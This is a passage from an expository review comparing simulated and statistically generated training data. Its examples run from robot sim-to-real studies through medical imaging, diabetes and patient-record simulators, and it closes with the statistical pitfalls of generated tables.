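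In the thrown-ball example, the developer could multiply the drag-free distance by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.0 in each run. The true factor, 0.9, lies inside that range. A throwing machine that can't detect where its balls land has to use one speed for each target. It would base that speed on the middle of the range, and would miss by about 11% if the true factor were at either end. A machine that can detect where its first throw lands can calculate the factor and correct the second. A wider range covers more possible conditions, but it increases the possible error of a machine that can't correct its throws.

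Tobin, Fong and colleagues made the method popular with *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017). They trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. On real photographs, it located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter.

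Other researchers randomized a simulator's physics as well as its images. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI started with a single simulated environment and automatically widened the range of each setting, such as the cube's size or the friction of the fingers, whenever the policy performed well at the edge of the current range. The policy also had a memory, which let it adapt to the particular hand and cube. A conventional algorithm chose which faces to turn, and the policy moved the fingers. The real hand solved the cube in six of ten attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo and in two of ten when it took 26.

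Neither study isolated the effect of each setting on a modern robot model. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did so with a two-armed robot in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, on 100 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. The table shows real-world success rates averaged over five tasks, with 1,560 trials per row.

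| Settings varied in the simulator | Average success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background and table textures | 15% |
| Camera position, by up to 1 cm | 21% |
| Table height, by up to 3 cm either way | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

The small changes in geometry helped more than thousands of textures. A likely reason is that the policy received ordinary images from a single camera, with no depth measurements. If the table is always at the same height in simulation, a policy can learn to match each point in the image to a fixed arm position, which will be wrong when the real table is slightly higher.

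The training method also mattered. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues let a similar model practise by trial and error in a simulator without randomization. Its average real-world success rate rose from 5.6% to 33.4%, and randomizing the practice runs raised it to 42.8%. During practice, a policy's own mistakes put it in awkward positions that demonstrations of success rarely include. Some failures that look like a reality gap may therefore come from situations missing from the training data, which a more accurate simulator wouldn't fix.

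### Adding simulated data to real demonstrations

Developers who have some real demonstrations can mix them with simulated ones. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested such co-training on six tasks. A robot arm moved objects from a kitchen counter to a sink or cabinet and closed a cabinet door. A humanoid robot moved a cup and a milk carton, and poured a ping-pong ball from a cup into a bowl.

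The researchers recorded 50 real demonstrations for each kitchen task and 20 for each humanoid task, and combined them with two kinds of simulated data. The first came from simulations they built of the six tasks, with the right goals and types of object but different shapes and textures. The second came from simulations of household tasks that other people had designed or that the researchers had built without these six tasks in mind. For both kinds, a program produced thousands of demonstrations from a much smaller number of human ones by shifting the recorded movements to fit new object positions.

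| Training data | Average success over six tasks |
|---|---|
| Real only | 45.3% |
| Real and general simulations | 73.5% |
| Real and simulations of the same tasks | 81.5% |
| All three | 83.2% |

The paper lists averages of 76.8% and 81.1% for the two middle rows, but the six results in each row average 73.5% and 81.5%. The averages for the first and last rows are correct.

A large part of the increase from 45.3% to 83.2% came from the cabinet door task, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Over the other five tasks, the average rose from 52% to 80%. The number of trials per task ranged from 10 to 36, and the humanoid received half credit for picking up an object without finishing the task. Maddukuri and colleagues also tested each policy at three points in its training and reported the best result. If a policy's true success rate were 50%, the best of three sets of ten trials would average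 about 63%. They did this for every policy, so it inflates the scores more than the differences between them.

The simulated objects didn't have to match the real ones closely, but the camera position mattered. When the researchers rendered the simulations from the default viewpoint instead of one close to the real camera's, success fell from 67% to 56% on the sink task and from 95% to 70% on the cup task. An approximate camera match was enough, since the humanoid's real camera distorted the image like a fisheye lens and the simulated one did not.

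Success also depended on the proportion of simulated data. With 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of the cup task, drawing 99% of the training examples from the simulation worked best. Raising the share to as much as 99.9% cut success from 95% to 60%.

Simulated data helped fill gaps in the real demonstrations. In one test, the researchers removed every real demonstration in which the object started in the middle of the work area, then tested the robots with the object placed there. Adding simulated demonstrations that covered the middle raised the humanoid's success rate from 43% to 100% and the arm's from 11% to 28%.

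Wei and colleagues found that the benefit of simulated data depends on how scarce real data is. They tested each block-pushing policy in 20 real trials. With 10 real demonstrations, adding simulated data in the best proportion raised the number of successes from 2 to 14, and with 50 it raised them from 10 to 19. With 150 real demonstrations, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials without any simulated data, so the test could not measure any further improvement.

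### Matching the world and matching the motion

A simulated demonstration can be wrong about the world, for instance by placing the table too low. It can also show a movement that works but that no human demonstrator would make. *Getting Out and Getting Back* (Liu, Kim et al., 2026) separated these two differences in a task where a robot with a humanlike hand had to pick objects from a moving conveyor belt and sort them by colour.

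They built two simulated worlds. One was based on careful measurements of the cameras, the layout and the arm's responses. The other used standard specifications and tape-measure readings, which put the head camera 3 cm from its true position and the belt 14 mm too low. In each world, they generated about 1,500 demonstrations by adapting recorded human movements and about 1,500 with a motion planner. They added the same 100 real demonstrations to each of the four sets, trained a policy on each set, and ran 50 real trials per policy.

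| | Human-like motion | Planned motion |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully matched world | 43 successes (86%) | 38 (76%) |
| Roughly matched world | 34 (68%) | 29 (58%) |

The policy trained on the real demonstrations alone succeeded in 26 trials (52%). Success rates averaged 18 percentage points higher with the matched world and 10 points higher with human-like motion. Liu and colleagues warn that many of the confidence intervals overlap and treat these differences as trends. Pooling the trials makes the effect of matching the world fairly convincing, with 81 successes in 100 trials against 63 without it. The difference for human-like motion, 77 against 67, could easily be chance. Even the result for the matched world comes from one task and one trained policy per combination.

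The advantage of a matched world was larger in conditions that the real demonstrations didn't cover, such as a faster belt or red lighting. In those conditions, policies trained with the matched world succeeded in 37 of 52 trials, and the others in 25 of 52. In familiar conditions, they succeeded in 44 and 38 of 48 trials, respectively. One rollout suggests why. The robot approached an object as a person would, missed it, then sped up along the belt and caught it. The training set didn't include the human demonstrators' failed attempts, so this recovery probably came from the simulated data. Such a movement works on a real robot only if the real arm and belt behave as the simulated ones did.

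The results also bear on Levine's prediction that simulated data will lose value as models improve. Liu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a model four times as large that had already been trained on many other robot tasks. Adding the best simulated data raised its successes from 28 to 45 out of 50. The smaller model also gained 17, though two models are too few to establish a trend. With 1,000 real demonstrations and no simulated ones, the larger model succeeded 41 times. It was less sensitive to how the simulated data was made, and even data from the roughly matched world with planned motion raised its successes to 40.

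### Leaving out the real demonstrations

If a simulator is accurate enough, real demonstrations may be unnecessary. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot on three tasks that combine walking with handling objects: putting a banana in a basket, squatting to pick up a hat and placing it on a cabinet, and closing a cabinet door with its foot before carrying a fruit basket to a stool.

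The researchers reconstructed the room from smartphone images and steered the simulated robot through 15 demonstrations of each task. A program then generated variations of these demonstrations and kept the quarter to a third that succeeded in the simulator. The researchers fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, an existing robot model, on these successful attempts and ran 20 real trials per task.

| Demonstrations per task | Successes in 60 real trials |
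|---|---|
| 100 real | 28 (47%) |
| 100 simulated | 26 (43%) |
| 100 real and 400 simulated | 28 (47%) |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 32 (53%) |
| 800 simulated | 40 (67%) |

One simulated demonstration was about as useful as a real one here, which is a strong result for the simulator. More surprisingly, adding 100 real demonstrations to the 800 simulated ones lowered successes from 40 to 32. The drop could be chance, but even so, the real data evidently didn't help much. The real demonstrations added no positions that the simulated ones didn't already cover.

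Yang and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller experiment with the banana. They recorded 25 real demonstrations with it on the lower part of the table and generated 25 simulated ones with it on the upper part. A policy trained on the mixture succeeded in 6 of 10 real trials. They then had the real robot repeat the simulated movements and replaced the simulated images with photographs of it doing so. A policy trained on the result succeeded in all 10 trials. The simulated movements were therefore sound, and the mixture of two visual styles seems to have caused the failures, although five trials per position is weak evidence.

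GR00T had already been trained extensively, and the robot worked in the room the researchers had reconstructed, so this isn't the test that would count most against Levine. The result also depends on the task. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning*, trained a two-fingered hand to slide and turn objects without letting go. Each finger can switch between a slippery and a grippy surface. A camera tracks a marker on the object, and the policy receives only positions and angles, so unrealistic images can't affect it.

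In one study, researchers collected 100 real demonstrations in an hour and 10,000 simulated ones in half an hour for each of five objects. They had calibrated the simulator against real movements and randomized its settings. In 30 real trials per object, the average success rate was 32% with simulated data alone, 54% with real data alone and 71% with both. The visual mismatch that Yang and colleagues suspected can't explain why simulated data alone did worse than real data alone. The gap probably comes from the way real objects slip and roll against the fingers.

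### Physics or appearance

Wei and colleagues concluded that accurate physics may matter more than realistic images, while Jin and colleagues concluded the reverse.

Wei and colleagues compared the effects of differences in physics and colour in a stand-in for reality, where they could remove one difference at a time and run up to 200 trials per policy. Their ordinary simulator used simplified physics that ignores momentum. When they replaced this with the stand-in's physics, the policy did 15.5% better. Shifting the objects' colours made little difference.

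Making the images identical even lowered success slightly. The two worlds still had different physics and so required different actions, but the policy could no longer distinguish them. Adding an input identifying the world restored the lost performance. Once the physics was identical too, matching the images helped. This may explain why realistic images helped so much in the banana experiment, where the simulated actions already worked on the real robot and the policy did not need to treat the two kinds of data differently.

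Jin and colleagues tested their policies on the real robot. They compared their best simulator, which traces rays of light, with one that had simpler rendering and another that had highly unrealistic physics. For the unrealistic physics, they cut friction from 0.5 to 0.001 and gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s², and made objects slightly bouncy.

| Task | Best simulator | Simple rendering | Absurd physics |
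|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two bowls | 63% | 42% | 59% |
| Press a bell | 50% | 13% | 40% |
| Place a cup on a coaster | 41% | 15% | 36% |
| Pick up two bottles | 24% | 6% | 12% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 12% | 0% | 3% |

Simple rendering hurt performance more than absurd physics did on every task. Each policy had 520 trials on the cup task and 260 on each of the others, so chance can't account for this pattern. Raising the rendering from the medium level to the highest increased success on the cup task from 23% to 41%, so Jin and colleagues' claim that rendering beyond a medium level brought only marginal gains is true of the bell task but not of the cup task.

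Differences between the two studies probably explain most of their disagreement. Wei and colleagues included 50 demonstrations from the target world in the training data, which taught the policy what that world looked like. Jin and colleagues trained their policies without any real images of the tasks, so the policies' success depended on how closely the rendered images resembled real ones.

The tasks also differ in how accurate the simulated physics must be. A pushed block's motion depends on friction and the exact point of contact, and the robot has to respond to it throughout the push. In the bell task, the simulator only has to put the bell in the right place, because a policy that imitates demonstrations learns where to move the arm, and the correct movement is nearly the same whatever the friction.

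The errors in the two studies also can't be compared in size. A colour shift and a missing momentum term have no common scale, so neither study shows whether accurate physics or accurate appearance matters more in general. Repeating the experiment of Jin and colleagues with 50 real demonstrations added to each training set would test the first explanation. If it is right, simple rendering should reduce performance much less.

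### Which tasks tolerate which errors

Simulated images can be cruder for training a robot to walk to a target than for training it to grasp an object. Yang and colleagues trained one policy on images from an ordinary mesh model of the room and another on images from a more realistic reconstruction, with 100 simulated demonstrations each. With the crude images, the humanoid reached the table in 18 of 20 trials but picked up the banana in only 3. With the realistic ones, it reached the table in all 20 and picked up the banana in 10. A robot can stop several centimetres from the ideal spot and still reach the table, but its hand has much less room for error. Walking does require an accurate model of how the motors respond, which is why developers of walking robots put so much work into calibration.

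A firm grasp often works even when the simulated friction and weight are wrong, because the fingers close until they hold the object, and the arm then carries it along. With the absurd physics, success at stacking bowls hardly fell, but success at picking up two bottles fell by half, perhaps because bottles tip and slip more easily than bowls. Grasping is much more sensitive to errors in position, such as those from a misplaced camera, a table at the wrong height or a belt in the wrong place.

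Pushing, striking and turning an object in the hand require accurate contact physics. Success on the hammer task fell by about three quarters in the absurd world, and the two-fingered hand did poorly after training in simulation even though its developers had calibrated the simulator. For such tasks, real demonstrations are worth collecting even when simulated ones cost almost nothing.

Long tasks need more accuracy at every stage, as the simulation lemma would suggest. After training on 800 simulated demonstrations, the humanoid reached the table in all 20 banana trials, picked up the banana in 15 and put it in the basket in 12. An error that makes a quarter of attempts fail may be acceptable in a task with a single grasp, but if four stages in a row each had that failure rate, fewer than a third of attempts would succeed.

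These experiments offer little guidance on cloth, food and liquids. Maddukuri and colleagues note that soft objects and liquids remain difficult to simulate accurately, and their pouring task used a ping-pong ball instead of a liquid. For these materials, a developer may do better with real demonstrations or with a world model fitted to recordings.

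## Which kind to trust when the mechanism is only partly known: evidence from medicine

The human body is at least as hard to simulate as cloth or liquids, but some processes in medicine follow well-understood laws. Physicists can calculate how X-rays pass through tissue, and physiologists have useful but incomplete equations for blood sugar. Biologists know only some of the rules by which cells drive inflammation, and nobody has equations for what a doctor will write in a patient's record. Simulated data becomes harder to trust in roughly that order. Statistically generated data isn't always the better choice for a poorly understood process, though, because there may also be very little data about it.

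### X-rays simulated from scans of real people

An X-ray beam weakens exponentially as it crosses the body:

I = I₀ · exp(−Σ μᵢdᵢ)

Here I₀ is the beam's initial intensity, dᵢ is the thickness of each material in its path, and μᵢ is how strongly that material absorbs X-rays. With illustrative μ values of 0.2 per cm for soft tissue and 0.5 per cm for bone, 13.5% of a beam gets through 10 cm of soft tissue. If 2 cm of that path is bone, only 7.4% gets through, so bone stands out in the image.

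A computed tomography (CT) scan records how strongly each part of the body absorbs X-rays, in three dimensions. A program can trace rays through the scan to calculate the X-ray image from any angle. Only the imaging is simulated, since the anatomy comes from a real person.

Gao, Killeen and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic data accelerates the development of generalizable learning-based algorithms*, tested this approach, which they call SyntheX, on the kind of images surgeons use during operations. They had 366 real hip X-rays from six cadavers and a CT scan of each cadaver. For each X-ray, they worked out the machine's position and simulated the same view from the CT scan, so the real and simulated sets differed only in appearance. They trained networks to find 14 landmarks on the bones and tested each network on real X-rays of a cadaver not in its training data. They trained all the networks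 in the table with strong random changes to the images' appearance, a form of domain randomization.

| Training images | Average landmark error |
|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 6.46 mm |
| Realistic simulation of the same views | 6.44 mm |
| Less realistic simulation of the same views | 7.18 mm |
| Very simple simulation of the same views | 10.50 mm |
| Realistic simulation, larger set | 5.95 mm |

The errors cover only the landmarks that a network located with high confidence. With matched views, training on realistic simulated images worked as well as training on real ones. The larger simulated set, with up to 10,000 images from 20 other CT scans, lowered the error further, though possibly by chance. The larger set clearly improved bone outlining, raising the Dice score from 0.79 to 0.86. The Dice score is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect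 match.

Results on two other tasks varied with how well the researchers knew the object in the image. For a flexible surgical tool, whose exact shape they had in a design file, training on simulated images gave an average error of 1.10 mm, compared with 1.19 mm for real images. For lung damage from COVID-19, training on simulated images reached 85.0% accuracy, compared with 94.0% for real images. The X-ray physics was the same, but the simulated lungs came from different patients, and different experts had marked the damage in the real images. A program had outlined the damage in the CT scans, so the simulated labels could be wrong. Gao and colleagues offer another explanation, that simulation helps most where real images are scarce, and the lung task had plenty.

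Later work in the same field has removed some of these uncertainties and found others. *Rapid patient-specific neural networks for intraoperative X-ray to volume registration* describes a system that simulates training images from the patient's own scan before surgery, so it doesn't have to generalize from other people's anatomy. *Pelphix* (2023) simulates the whole sequence of X-rays in an operation to repair a broken pelvis. A network trained on these sequences could recognize the stages of procedures performed on cadavers. But knowing X-ray physics isn't enough to predict what a surgeon will do next, and the researchers expect the best systems to need further training on real sequences to account for human behaviour.

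Good results on simulated tests can also be misleading. Osman, Crowley and Gordon (2022), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks for Optical Property Mapping using Synthetic Image Data*, rendered images of tissue under patterned light and trained a network to estimate how much light each point absorbs and scatters. Its error was about 1% on simulated images. When they compared it with a network trained on laboratory images, the error was between 6% and 12%, even though they had mixed 10% laboratory data into the training set.

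### Brain scans that look like no real scan

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is harder for networks than X-ray because the same tissue can look bright or dark depending on the scanner's settings. A network that outlines brain structures well on one type of MRI scan may fail on another.

Billot, Greve and colleagues (2023), in *SynthSeg*, solved this without trying to make realistic images. They started with 1,020 maps of real brains in which every point carries a label such as "hippocampus". For each training image, their program:

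1. picks a map and bends it slightly to vary the anatomy
2. draws a random brightness for each structure and fills the structure with random values around it
3. adds the uneven shading typical of MRI
4. blurs the result to imitate a scan with thick slices.

The network then learns to recover the map from the image. It never trains on a real scan, and many of its training images have contrasts that no scanner would produce.

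On one type of real scan, SynthSeg had a Dice score of 0.88, compared with 0.91 for networks trained on real scans of that type. On nine other sets of scans, it did better than every other method in the comparison, including some that retrain for each new type of scan. The researchers also made the training images more realistic by restricting them to the contrast and resolution of the test scans. This lowered the Dice score by an average of 0.026, even though they retrained the network for each type.

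That result differs from SyntheX's, where more realistic images worked better. X-rays of bone all look broadly alike, so a simulator can aim at one appearance, while MRI scans vary so much that wide coverage is more useful than a close match to any one type. Randomizing the brightness also keeps the labels correct, even on strange-looking images, because a hippocampus stays in the same place whether it looks bright or dark.

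The anatomy couldn't be invented so freely. Software made most of the maps by outlining the anatomy in real scans, including those of 500 older people, some with Alzheimer's disease. Adding these automatic maps to 20 hand-drawn ones raised the Dice score by 0.047 on the 30 patients with the most enlarged fluid spaces in the brain. Randomly bending the hand-drawn maps had evidently not produced brains like these.

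The comparison is limited because software also produced the "correct" outlines for many of the test scans, so Billot and colleagues treat differences between Dice scores above 0.85 on those scans as meaningless. They confirmed the main findings on scans outlined by hand. The method has since spread to other tasks. *Synthetic data in generalizable, learning-based neuroimaging* reviews versions that remove the skull from an image, align two scans or sharpen a blurred one, and *Robust machine learning segmentation for large-scale analysis* adapts the approach to the highly varied scans in hospital archives.

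### Simulated mammograms

SyntheX and SynthSeg both took their anatomy from real people. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have simulated the anatomy too. *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023) presents their M-SYNTH collection, made from 1,200 digital breasts. A program builds each breast from fat, glands, ducts and vessels, and inserts a tumour in half of them. It then compresses each breast as a mammography machine would and follows individual X-ray photons through it to a simulated detector.

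The simulation is mainly meant for testing AI systems under controlled conditions. The researchers imaged the simulated breasts at five doses of radiation between 20% and 100% of the recommended one, which would be unethical to do to a patient. As expected, a network found tumours less often in dense breasts and more often when the tumour itself was dense. It did best at doses somewhat below the recommended one. This result doesn't justify giving patients less radiation, because the network worked on images of only 224 by 224 pixels, which may have hidden much of the noise that a low dose causes.

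Sizikova and colleagues have some evidence that the simulation is accurate enough for comparing imaging methods. An earlier study with the same software reproduced the outcome of a clinical trial in which hundreds of women had both ordinary and three-dimensional mammograms. That result doesn't show that a network will be as accurate on patients as it is on simulated breasts.

*T-SYNTH* (Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues, 2025), from the same FDA laboratory, added three-dimensional images and used the data for training. It contains 9,000 simulated cases, half with a tumour grown according to equations for nutrients, pressure and the stiffness of the surrounding tissue. Adding these images to a limited set of patient images helped networks detect real tumours. Manufacturers keep secret how they turn a three-dimensional scan into the flat image that most patient collections contain, so the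 researchers had to approximate that step.

However, training on simulated tumours can increase false alarms. In *Impact of synthetic data on training a deep learning model*, researchers added simulated tumours to mammograms taken with a contrast dye. When there were few real cases, the added tumours helped the network find more of the real ones but also made it raise more false alarms. The network found a fairly large number of cancers even when it had trained on no real ones.

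Both FDA papers also give a reason for preferring a simulator to a generative model. No imaging system records everything, and a generative model can learn only what appears in the images, including the scanner's noise. If two tissues overlap in every mammogram, the model cannot learn where one ends and the other begins, whereas in a simulator the boundary is known because the developer placed both tissues. Wiedeman and colleagues add that people most need synthetic data for the kinds of patients who are rare or missing in a generative model's training data.

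### Generated scans for groups with few images

Even so, a generative model can help such patients. Hospitals need this kind of help because diagnostic AI often works less well at a new site. *Synthetically enhanced* cites an evaluation of four commercial systems whose sensitivity in detecting a collapsed lung ranged from 63% to 90%.

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on microscope slides of tissue, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They could specify the diagnosis and attributes such as the patient's sex, and used this control to generate more images for groups with few real ones. Classifiers trained on both real and generated images were more accurate for these groups than those trained on real images alone, especially on data from other hospitals or populations.

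This doesn't refute the FDA researchers' objection. A diffusion model can combine what it learned about a disease from one group with what it learned about appearance from another, but if the disease looks different in the second group and the training images contain no such cases, the model can't learn that difference. McDuff and colleagues describe a subtler danger for rare diseases. If most images of the disease are generated and most healthy ones are real, a classifier may learn to detect traces of the generator instead of the disease.

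People are poor judges of whether such traces exist. *The Role of Synthetic Data and Generative AI in Breast Imaging* describes a test in which 55 radiologists and 62 other people tried to tell real mammograms from those made by a generative adversarial network (GAN). Only one of the 117 could do so reliably. Images that look right can still be a poor guide to the disease. Wiedeman and colleagues cite Kelkar and others (2023), who trained GANs on simulated medical images and found that the output differed from the training images in several features that matter to doctors.

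### Both kinds on the same task

The fairest comparison in medical imaging is *2D Versus 3D Diffusion for In Silico Training* (Rapuri, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which uses the hip X-rays from the SyntheX experiment. It compares networks trained on real X-rays, on X-rays simulated from CT scans, and on X-rays from a diffusion model. The diffusion model received an outline of the bones from the required angle and generated a realistic X-ray around it.

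The table gives the results for the cadaver with the most difficult set of angles. "Matched" means the training images showed the same views as the real X-rays of the other cadavers. For the "extra views", the researchers produced 500 images per cadaver from slightly different angles. The confidence columns show the average error for a network's high-confidence landmarks alone, and then with less certain ones included.

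| Training images | High confidence | Medium or higher | Low or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, matched | 4.38 mm | 7.43 mm | 14.65 mm |
| Simulated, matched | 4.37 mm | 11.08 mm | 12.70 mm |
| Diffusion, matched | 4.84 mm | 7.59 mm | 16.80 mm |
| Simulated, extra views | 4.87 mm | 6.02 mm | 9.73 mm |
| Diffusion, extra views | 4.47 mm | 10.12 mm | 15.09 mm |

At high confidence, all five are about equally good, and the small advantage of diffusion with extra views could be chance. A network that is sure of only a few easy landmarks also has an advantage at this level. At lower confidence, extra views helped the simulated set a great deal but had mixed effects on the diffusion set. One would expect this, because the simulation uses the law of absorption, which holds at every angle, while the diffusion model had to learn from a few hundred X-rays how bones look from angles those X-rays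 barely covered.

Rapuri and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion, writing that extra views cut the diffusion-trained network's error at medium confidence from 12.17 to 10.12 mm. But 12.17 mm is the average for all six cadavers, while 10.12 mm appears to be the result for this one alone. If so, the extra views raised the error on this cadaver, which was 7.59 mm without them. The evidence is weak either way, because it comes from one cadaver and the 10.12 mm figure has a margin of error of more than 5 mm.

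The simulator needed CT scans but no real X-rays, while the diffusion model needed real X-rays for training and, in this experiment, CT scans for its bone outlines. Only the simulator would be available for a new tool or operation with no X-rays to learn from.

### Blood sugar and the simulated patient

The physics of imaging can't predict how a patient's body will respond to treatment. The best-known simulator of such a response is the UVA/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator, developed at the University of Virginia and the University of Padua. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. The simulator is meant for testing an "artificial pancreas", in which a program uses readings from a glucose sensor to control an insulin pump.

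The simulator keeps account of glucose in two pools, Gp in the blood and organs that exchange glucose with it quickly, and Gt in slower tissues such as muscle:

dGp/dt = EGP + Ra − Uii − E − k₁Gp + k₂Gt

dGt/dt = −Uid + k₁Gp − k₂Gt

EGP is the glucose released by the liver, and Ra is the glucose arriving from a meal. Uii is the glucose used by the brain and some other organs regardless of insulin, and E is the glucose removed by the kidneys. Uid is the glucose taken up by muscle and fat, which rises with insulin. The terms with k₁ and k₂ represent glucose moving between the pools.

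The accounting is certain, because glucose that leaves one pool must go somewhere, but the formulas for the individual terms are less certain. The developers chose a shape for each formula, such as an uptake that levels off at high glucose, and fitted it to data. Much of that data came from 204 people who ate a meal containing traceable glucose, which let researchers measure the separate flows. Those people didn't have diabetes, so the developers had to infer how the parameters differ in people who do.

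In 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing insulin control programs before human trials. *In silico preclinical trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the accepted version, which has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Their parameters span the variation in real patients. The simulator also models glucose sensor errors and insulin pump behaviour.

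The acceptance was narrow. The simulator can rule out a control program that gives dangerous doses, and may do so better than an animal whose metabolism differs from a person's, but establishing that a program is safe for patients still takes a human trial. An error in the simulator would therefore usually be found under medical supervision. Pasculli and colleagues note that regulators have accepted mechanistic models for decades, for example to predict how a drug's concentration in the body changes over time.

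The developers have since corrected several omissions. A 2013 version improved the response to low blood sugar and added glucagon, a hormone that raises it. A 2018 version let insulin sensitivity vary over the day, as it does in real patients, so researchers could simulate a whole day realistically instead of a single meal. Exercise, stress and illness also change how much insulin a person needs, but they are much harder to put into equations.

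Researchers also use the simulator to generate training data. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, let a program learn insulin dosing by trial and error on 30 virtual patients. It roughly halved a measure of risk from high and low blood sugar compared with a conventional controller. But they tested it in the same simulator, so the program may have exploited simplifications that don't hold for real patients. The FDA's acceptance doesn't cover this problem, because a simulator that is good at exposing bad controllers may still be unsuitable for training them. A controller trained there for thousands of virtual days can adapt to the simulator's errors, unlike one that an engineer designed from general principles.

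### Patient records without equations

A patient's record depends on disease, but also on whether the patient goes to the doctor, which tests the hospital orders and how staff enter the results. Synthea, an open-source program, generates artificial patient records from disease modules. Each module is a flow chart in which a virtual patient moves from state to state. In a simplified module for ear infections, a child might have a certain yearly chance of falling ill, wait a day or two, visit a clinic, receive an antibiotic with a probability of 80%, and recover. The order of events in the modules comes from medical guidelines, and most of the probabilities come from published statistics.

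This mixture explains why researchers disagree about how to classify Synthea. In *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data*, Miletic and Sariyar (2025) describe its transitions as rule-based but list it among statistical methods, and their review's criteria excluded rule-based simulations. *Validating methods for inferring co-occurring diseases* classes it as data-driven, though it also has a hybrid category for methods that combine rules with data. Hybrid seems the best description. When deciding whether to trust the records, it is more useful to ask separately whether the flow chart is complete and whether the probabilities suit the population.

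Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019) checked both in *The validity of synthetic clinical data*. They calculated four standard measures of the quality of care for about 1.2 million virtual residents of Massachusetts. Hospitals and insurers report the same measures for real patients.

| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date with colorectal cancer screening | 63% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
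| Died within 30 days of a severe attack of chronic lung disease | 0.7% | 7% | 8% |
| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Blood pressure under control after a diagnosis of hypertension | 0% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

Synthea came fairly close on screening, which follows a guideline, but did much worse on what happens to patients after treatment. The zeros come from omissions in the flow charts, since a virtual patient can't have a complication that no one has written into the module. The death rate rose to 5.7% when the researchers counted deaths more broadly, so part of that gap came from how Synthea recorded events. These results apply to the modules as they were then, and developers can add what was missing. But they first have to know what is missing, which is hard to tell from a dataset of 1.2 million plausible patients.

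A generator fitted to hospital records would probably have reproduced the complication rate, because complications appear in the records, but it would also have reproduced local habits. If a hospital tests only its sickest patients for some condition, the generated records will show the condition mainly in very sick people, and the model has no separate parts for the disease and the testing policy. In Synthea, a researcher can change the policy without changing the disease. This makes Synthea better for testing software or trying out a change in screening, while a fitted generator is better for studying patterns in the hospital it came from, if that hospital has enough patients.

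### False confidence from generated tables

Even a fitted generator that closely matches its data can mislead people who use its output for statistics. Miletic and Sariyar reviewed 115 studies of generators for health data that changes over time. Most of the studies checked averages and correlations, or whether a prediction model trained on the generated data worked. Few checked whether a researcher would reach valid conclusions from the generated data.

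The problem appears even in the simplest case. Suppose that 100 real patients take a drug that has no effect on blood pressure. Their readings still change by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. The average change then has a standard error, its typical distance from the true value of zero, of 10/√100 = 1 mmHg. Someone fits a normal distribution to the 100 changes and generates m new patients from it. The average of the generated changes has two sources of error, the original sample and the new random draws, so its variance is

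σ²/n + σ²/m

where σ is the standard deviation and n the number of real patients. An analyst who treats the generated patients as real will calculate only σ²/m.

| Generated patients | Standard error the analyst calculates | True standard error | Chance of a false "significant" effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 mmHg | 1.41 mmHg | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 mmHg | 1.05 mmHg | 55% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 mmHg | 1.00 mmHg | 85% |

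The chance should be 5%. Generating more patients raises it further, because the calculated error keeps shrinking while the true error can't fall below that of the 100 real patients. In this case the analyst can get the true standard error by multiplying the calculated one by √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of generated patients and n is the number of real patients the generator learned from, but the analyst has to know n.

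Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, found that this correction works much less well for data generated by neural networks. They generated tables with several kinds of model and counted how often a standard test reported an effect that didn't exist. Without the correction, the rate was far too high, even when the estimates were right on average. For the neural networks, it stayed too high after the correction. One reason is that estimates from these models approach the truth more slowly than usual as the real sample grows, so the correction understates their error.

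A simulator also causes false confidence. Synthea has no rule that produces the complications, so simulating a million patients will give a complication rate of zero with a very small margin of error. That margin measures only the randomness of the run, not the error from the missing rule. Both kinds of data are therefore safer for training a prediction model, which researchers can then test on real patients, than for directly estimating a treatment's effect.

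### Molecules measured a few times in a few patients

Unlike records, which exist in large numbers, the data An and Cockrell need is scarce, and the mechanism is also only partly known. They want to use the levels of signalling proteins in a patient's blood to forecast how that patient's inflammation will develop and to test drugs against it. Doctors measure these proteins at most a few times during a hospital stay, and usually only for research.

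Their case against fitted models is that there can never be enough data. Their data covers nine proteins. Even if each protein could only be high or low, measuring all nine three times would allow about 134 million patterns. Each protein biologists add multiplies that number by eight, so the shortage of data grows as the science advances.

The argument is broadly sound but somewhat overstated. Proteins in the same pathway rise and fall together, so real patients show only a small share of the possible patterns, and a fitted model can learn which ones. An and Cockrell also object that one can't assume such measurements follow a normal distribution, since the proteins influence one another. That is a fair objection to older statistical methods, but not to adversarial networks or diffusion models, which don't make that assumption. Their objection that data is scarce is much stronger. They also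 point out that people can't spot badly generated protein data the way they can spot a badly generated photograph, because nobody knows how a protein's level should change over two weeks.
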